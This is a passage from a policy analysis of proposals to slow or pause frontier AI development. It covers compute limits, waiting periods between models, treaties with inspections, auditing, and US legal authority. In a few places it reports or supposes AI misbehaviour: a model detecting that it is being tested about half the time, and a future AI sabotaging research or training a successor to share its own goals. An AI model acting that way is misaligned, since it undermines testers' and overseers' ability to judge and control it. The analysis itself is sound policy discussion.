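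### Who would control the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who could switch it off. A government could use that power to punish a company it disliked or favour one that supported it. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam also complained that incumbents with large legal teams would end up writing the rules.

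Amodei has proposed safeguards against political abuse of the blocking power. In June, he wanted to limit it to four kinds of risk and protect it against political favouritism. In November, he asked for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The FRONTIER Act would also allow some court review. These safeguards wouldn't stop a determined government, but officials can already pressure companies, as Anthropic's suspension of Fable and Mythos showed. A public procedure with a right of appeal might make that pressure less arbitrary. But it would also give the government a formal power over training that it doesn't clearly have now, and that power could be abused.

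Officials might also not use the power. Alaga and Schuett warned that a government might expect its regulator to go easy on the industry. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's September essay, and an agency that answers to him could find every model acceptable. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, which would let them act if federal officials didn't.

The complaint about incumbents depends on which companies a law covers. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Hot Air claims that model legislation from Anthropic would cover any model trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use, whereas California and New York set their limits at 10²⁶. If this is right, the law could burden companies far from the frontier, but legislators could easily fix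 that by limiting it to larger companies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires licensed assessors only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending.

### If the agency is too slow

A proposed framework would require CAISI to test frontier models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that CAISI might not finish its tests in time. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up.

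Suppose companies submit 30 models a year and each test occupies a team for six weeks. Three teams can test 26 of them. If models are approved automatically when the agency misses its deadline, four reach the public without a finished test, and companies have a reason to submit models when the agency is busiest. If models must wait until testing is finished, the shortage delays four that may be safe. Google's four Gemini 4 releases came within about five weeks, so a shortage of testers is likely.

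Licensing private testers would add capacity but could create another bottleneck. Amuse warns that if only three firms qualified and each appointment took nine months, the shortage would work like a ban. The FRONTIER Act would have a federal watchdog examine the market for assessors every year. An agency could also reserve its full tests for models much more capable than their predecessors, though that would first require a reliable way to measure the difference.

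### Laws that rely on doubtful tests

A legal order to stop depends on evidence that a model is dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulating models one by one is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. According to Common Dreams, they feared companies would continue dangerous work with an official "stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety group, thought Amodei's proposals would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement.

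This objection is strong if officials must rely on one test just before release. It is weaker if they also have embedded evaluators, who can see training records and talk to staff, and if unclear results count against the developer. Neither measure would help with a model that was dangerous but looked safe on all the evidence. Official approval could then do harm by making everyone less careful. Amodei proposes that companies that comply with the law should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, so a pass would not protect them in court. That would give them a reason to look for dangers the regulator has missed, though compensation would be little use after a catastrophe.

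An American law would also not cover developers outside its jurisdiction. Hot Air cites an index on which a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's Astra. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought that pauses would be too short for Chinese companies to catch up. Amodei now puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so their argument holds only for short pauses. He would protect the lead by restricting chip exports to China, blocking remote access to data centres, and guarding model weights more closely.

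### The votes in Congress

None of this is law yet, and Trump opposes binding rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats from January 2027. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible for an AI bill. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

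Wiblin thinks narrower measures could win that many votes. For example, Congress could require companies to protect their weights from the Chinese government before they train more powerful models. Such a law would let the government delay training without first showing that a model was dangerous.

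## How an unconditional pause would work

An unconditional pause would stop AI developers however good their safeguards and test results. A law that only required them to secure their model weights before training would let companies that did so continue. The main designs for a pause differ in what starts it, what it covers, who enforces it and how it ends.

| Design | Trigger | Scope | Enforcement | End |
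|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Immediate | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Developers, or governments if they refuse | After at least six months |
| Compute limit | The law takes effect | Training runs above a set size | A regulator with records of chips and their use | The regulator raises or lifts the limit |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The treaty takes effect | Large training runs and some research | Chip tracking and inspections | AI development can go ahead safely |
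| Anthropic's wait | A new frontier model finishes training | Using that model in capability research | Anthropic | After 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed wait | The same, for a much more capable model | The same | A government agency | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides |

### A moratorium of fixed length

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while the laboratories and outside experts wrote shared safety rules. If the laboratories didn't quickly agree to pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

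No leading developer paused. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched the AI company xAI in July. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying alignment in the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The letter's scope would also have been hard to enforce, because a developer can't be sure how powerful a model will be until it has trained it. A regulator would have needed something it could measure before training. Another weakness was the fixed end date, since the six-month moratorium could have ended before the safety rules were written.

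Later appeals dropped the fixed length. In October 2025, the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be safe, and strong public support. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development. According to thezvi, he cited the Hugging Face attack and the companies' own promises to stop. He was in effect asking them to carry out a conditional pause whose conditions he thought had already been met. His letter gave no date or condition for restarting.

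### A limit on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and is easy to estimate in advance. If a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy for 90 days, the run will take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A regulator that knows how many chips the company has can check this figure without knowing anything about the model's abilities.

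The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer needs only a third as many operations each year to reach a given level. With a fixed limit, a run at the limit after two years is then equivalent to a run 3 × 3 = 9 times larger today. In general, if efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year and the limit is *L*, a run at the limit after *t* years is equivalent to one today of

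*L* × *a*^*t*.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency improves about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Amodei guessed about fourfold in January 2025, and the example in Anthropic's policy uses threefold. None of these figures includes the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in 2026. If that acceleration doubled the pace, a threefold yearly improvement would become ninefold.

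| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Years until a run at the limit equals one 10 times larger today | Years until it equals one 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5.3 times | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 9 times | 1.0 | 2.1 |

If training a dangerous model with today's methods would take ten times the compute limit, a fixed limit would prevent one for somewhere between one and four years. It might work for longer, because some improvements in methods help only in very large training runs. It might also fail sooner, because a developer can get better answers from a model by using more compute when running it, which a training limit doesn't count. The limit also has to cover all stages of training combined, or a company could pretrain up to the limit and then add a huge amount of reinforcement learning.

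A limit on training compute that rises each year slows AI development without stopping it. If the limit rises by half each year and efficiency triples, the largest permitted training run becomes 4.5 times as effective each year, compared with nine times in Anthropic's example of a normal year. To keep AI ability constant, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year. After six years it would be 1/729 of its original level and might cover universities and small companies that nobody had meant to regulate.

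Another approach limits the research that produces the efficiency gains. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed capacity goes to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of extremely fast AI-driven progress) by a year.

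A cap on the share of computing power used for research also becomes less effective if companies keep buying chips. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% leaves a company with a bit less than a quarter of its former research computing. If its total computing power triples each year, its research computing returns to the old amount after about 16 months. The regulator would have to lower the cap again or limit total computing power.

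### A treaty with inspections

PauseAI wants governments to sign a treaty that creates an international AI safety agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would need the new agency's approval to train or deploy the largest general-purpose models, and would get it only if they could guarantee safety.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would have to declare runs above 10²² operations and let the coalition monitor them. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a tiny amount for an AI company, would have to keep them in a registered facility.

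If today's largest training runs take around 10²⁷ operations, MIRI's limit is about a thousandth of that. But if training efficiency triples every year, a run at the limit would match today's frontier in a little over six years. If efficiency grows ninefold every year, it would take about three years. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, which would include much of the work on training efficiency.

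A ban on research into new training methods would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and inspectors can count the chips inside. A new training method may begin as a few pages of mathematics, so inspectors would have to depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Governments would also have to restrict what scientists may study.

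In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a less detailed plan, a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI. Scientific American reported that the company loosely compared it to the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog found the comparison with arms control discouraging. American inspections under a nuclear agreement began only in 1988, after decades of negotiation, when everyone knew what the weapons could do and the Soviet leader was unusually willing to compromise. AI inspections could at least follow those precedents, but no government has yet shown that it wants such a treaty enough to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

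### A waiting period after each new model

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much easier to start because it only bars the use of a new frontier model for capability research. Staff may use the model immediately for alignment, security and safety work, and may continue capability research with older models.

Amodei proposes a law requiring a longer wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", as Lifland quotes him. An agency could extend it substantially. Each model helps build a better one, and Amodei wants to keep this loop from "accelerating out of control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

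When each AI model helps build the next, a waiting period between models has more effect the faster that work goes. If each model needs 90 days of work by the previous one, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 16% longer and a 90-day wait doubles it. If AI shortens the work to ten days, the 14-day wait makes the cycle 2.4 times as long and the 90-day wait makes it ten times as long. However fast the research becomes, a 14-day wait limits development to about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait limits it to about four.

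In practice the delay is smaller because developers keep working with older models while they wait. Lifland estimated the effect of the 60-to-90-day rule if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which he called a generous assumption. It would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day rule, kept up throughout the same period, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. He stressed that all these estimates are medians of wide ranges.

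*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested a wait of perhaps nine months after training. This would also postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. One reader objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that developers would build up their models' abilities for months without learning how the models behave in real use. The reader also thought it would be hard to decide when training ends, because a company that keeps adjusting a model after its main training run could claim that the wait had begun months earlier.

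Nobody outside Anthropic is known to check the 14 days. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone logging which jobs use the new model, though the essay does suggest that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors verify the reports. Auditors need to see all of that computing power, since a company could otherwise run the forbidden work on machines nobody was watching.

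The auditing is still untested. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong incentive to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

### Where a pause still needs tests

A pause can start without an evaluation, but most of these designs need evaluations later, most clearly to decide when to resume. PauseAI and MIRI would both keep their restrictions until AI development is safe, and someone has to establish that it is. Capability evaluations won't be enough for a powerful model. The agency will need the kind of safety evaluation that Hubinger said in 2023 researchers couldn't yet do.

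There is little sign that testers can yet reliably establish whether a model is safe. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that outside testers found that, about half the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether it was safe. OpenAI could release Astra anyway. An agency that needed proof of safety before lifting a pause would have had to keep the pause in place, perhaps for many years.

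Exceptions to a pause would also require tests. A government might want to exempt a large model that predicts the weather or the shapes of proteins, or let a few developers exceed the limit for alignment research. It would have to check that the weather or protein model couldn't do much else and that the alignment researchers weren't mainly producing a stronger general model.

Regulators also have to notice when models below the limit become dangerous. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then in a little more than two years a model trained with a tenth of the computing limit will be as capable as one trained at the limit today. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure frontier abilities, partly with private tests that companies can't train for, and to tighten the limits if progress is too fast. A regulator could test the best small models every six months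 and lower the computing limit when one reaches a capability threshold. This would add a conditional pause to the unconditional one, and it could fail in the same ways as any conditional pause, although it would start from a lower level of ability.

Even the waiting period depends on a test to decide which models must wait. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If this meant a gain of five points on some index, a developer could produce ten models, each four points better than the last, and gain 40 points without ever waiting. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, but it would still need an index that tracked the dangerous abilities.

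### A jump when the pause ends

Opponents of a pause worry that progress would build up during it and then arrive all at once. Suppose chip factories keep working during a two-year halt to large training runs, and available computing power and efficiency each triple every year. When the pause ends, developers can immediately train a model with 81 times the effective computing power of the previous one. Without a pause, they would have reached the same level in smaller steps, with a chance to find problems along the way.

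Something similar has happened before, though not because of a pause. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes part of AI's rapid growth since 2022 to resources that already existed, such as factories making about 100 million graphics chips a year and vast amounts of digital text. Once ChatGPT showed what was possible, companies could quickly redirect these resources to AI.

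The remedy is to lift the limit gradually. If an agency allowed only a threefold increase in effective computing power at a time, the 81-fold backlog would take four steps, and developers could test their models after each one. A treaty could also restrict the production of advanced chips, as Karnofsky wanted, and companies would probably order fewer chips if they expected a long halt. The government would have to keep control after the pause formally ends, when companies will lobby hard to use the hardware they have bought. If the pause instead collapsed suddenly, it would produce the jump that its opponents fear.

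Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting AI progress only to resume it in a worse position would be a blunder. He prefers to adjust the speed of development as society becomes more or less able to cope, but complains that nobody knows what this would mean in practice. A regulator that slows development by precise amounts also needs better measurements than one that simply stops it.

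### Work moving abroad

A national pause doesn't bind developers in other countries, and companies might move their research to countries without a pause. In the United States, most of the argument over this problem is about China. The size of the problem depends on how long the pause lasts and how complete it is.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. They learn from American models' answers, published research and proven methods, and sometimes from stolen secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk predicts that limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

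The United States also has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). China might pool its chips while American companies stay separate, as Parrack notes, but if four companies split the American total equally, each would still have more than twice as much as all of China. However, a lead in chips helps only while companies are allowed to use them, and a strict limit on training would leave many chips idle or serving customers.

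These estimates concern a slowdown, so they are weak evidence about a full stop lasting several years. China could overtake the United States during such a stop even if it had less to copy. Lifland accepts this. He thinks safety research needs many years, and the American lead is far shorter, so he expects an international agreement will probably be necessary. He would still pause at once, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

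This plan avoids a permanent one-sided halt, but it requires the American government to judge when the talks have failed. The government could abandon them too early because companies want to restart, or too late because nobody wants to admit failure.

### Safety research without new models

A pause could also deprive safety researchers of the models they most need to study. Amodei makes the strongest case for this with his comparison to bacteria, since a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with models too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

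If he is right, the objection is much weaker in 2026. A pause in training doesn't take existing models away from researchers, and Rodriguez notes that the public could keep using them too. Amodei himself thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

During a long pause, researchers would eventually learn less from studying the same models, and methods that worked on them might fail on more powerful ones. Better models could also do some of the safety research, which Lifland and colleagues give as a reason to let capabilities advance whenever it is safe. A long pause would therefore probably need to let capabilities advance in small steps at some point, and each step would need tests.

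### Amodei's objections to a full pause

Amodei supports a slowdown but rejects a pause. In his November essay, he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. All three are reasons to think a pause is undesirable, but only the first explains why he also calls it infeasible.

Thezvi replies that the first reason applies to a unilateral pause by the United States. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone relevant joined. If Amodei would still reject the pause, he would have to justify that with the other two reasons.

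A serious reason not to pause is that it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A pause that delayed those cures by a year could lead to many deaths. Rodriguez answers that today's models could still transform medicine and science, which would reduce the loss but not remove it. The delay may still be worthwhile if it makes a catastrophe much less likely. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%. Someone who accepted that figure would tolerate a far longer delay than someone who thought the risk was tiny.

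Amodei's third reason is the hardest to assess. Thezvi found no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or how he would discover he was wrong. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Current tests can't settle this disagreement. That is a reason to gain time, but it doesn't show how much time would be enough.

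After the Hugging Face attack, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that nobody at a frontier company should still be doing capabilities research. He thought the danger was now great enough that it was rational for a company to stop even if others didn't, and that each company that stopped would make it easier for others to follow. Thezvi wasn't convinced but had become less sure. The stops of 2026 only weakly support Irving's argument, because rivals mostly carried on. However, none of those stops was a general halt to capabilities research.

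A pause also needs several things to go right, and the first is that a government adopts it.

### The “Pacing the Frontier” letter

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare for a slowdown. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, they asked it to support work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support.

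The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI down later, rather than for a pause. Dean Ball, who signed, told critics he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Thomas, another signatory, wanted time for better ways to see inside models, independent audits of AI companies and stronger control over AI systems. People with such different fears could sign the same letter because it didn't commit them to a date, limit or length.

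Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, think the letter depends on three unstated claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this automation would pose serious risks, and that being able to slow it down is a good way to deal with those risks. They find empirical evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but are less sure how much it would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be.

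In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a conditional plan. The government would first set thresholds at which automated research was likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that even this would do more good than harm, partly because a government might carry it out badly. They recommend preparing now because the option won't exist without preparation.

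### Could the US government start now?

A week after the letter, Lifland and colleagues claimed that the US government could already make companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". They thought preparation would make the slowdown more effective and less costly. Their simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training or research.

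They see this as a stopgap. The next step could be to require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, with auditors inside the companies. Most of the safety research would have to be public, so that a company couldn't easily disguise capability research as safety research. The nine-month wait is an alternative to this step.

Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company just below that limit would still run a risk of about 11% over a year, so the choice of limit would matter a great deal. They admit that this option relies on subjective judgements and would be hard to carry out competently.

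A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog raised a legal objection to the claim about readiness. No existing statute mentions limits on training runs or on the use of computing power. The president might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the commenter noted that the Supreme Court had recently ruled that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act was written to increase factory output, and using it to restrict data centres would be new. Even if an agency found a suitable statute, it would usually need 12 to 24 months to write the rule, and a judge could then suspend it.

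The commenter thought a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, even with steady political support. Congress has passed major reforms after disasters that everyone could see. It took about 15 months to pass its main banking reforms after the financial crisis, and about eight months to tighten corporate accounting rules after the energy company Enron collapsed.

Others replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those laws show that four to six years isn't a minimum. Congress could also write a simple limit into the statute instead of leaving an agency to draft it. They also replied that the executive had already pressured AI companies into complying without a law. Such pressure can sometimes work quickly, but a company that gives in over one product might go to court over an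 order to stop all frontier training.

Lifland and colleagues' case is therefore stronger on technology than on law. A temporary ban on training is simple to describe, and compliance can be at least partly checked. But the order would probably need support from Congress to survive a legal challenge and last long enough to matter. CBS News reported that the White House has continued to support rapid AI development.

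The Defense Production Act may be more useful for a voluntary slowdown. Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, suggests using the Act's provision for agreements between companies, which can protect participants from competition law. Developers could then coordinate delays and pay for outside evaluators. This would remove one obstacle to a pact between rivals but wouldn't compel any company to join.

Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thought the plan relied too heavily on auditors' access. METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, which the company could withdraw if an audit might delay training. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry, and auditors enforcing a pause would need a similar right, whatever triggers the pause.

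One reader who accepted much of the legal criticism suggested drafting a bill now so that Congress could adopt it after the next serious incident. The bill might require an unconditional pause, but Congress would have waited for a sign of danger before passing it.
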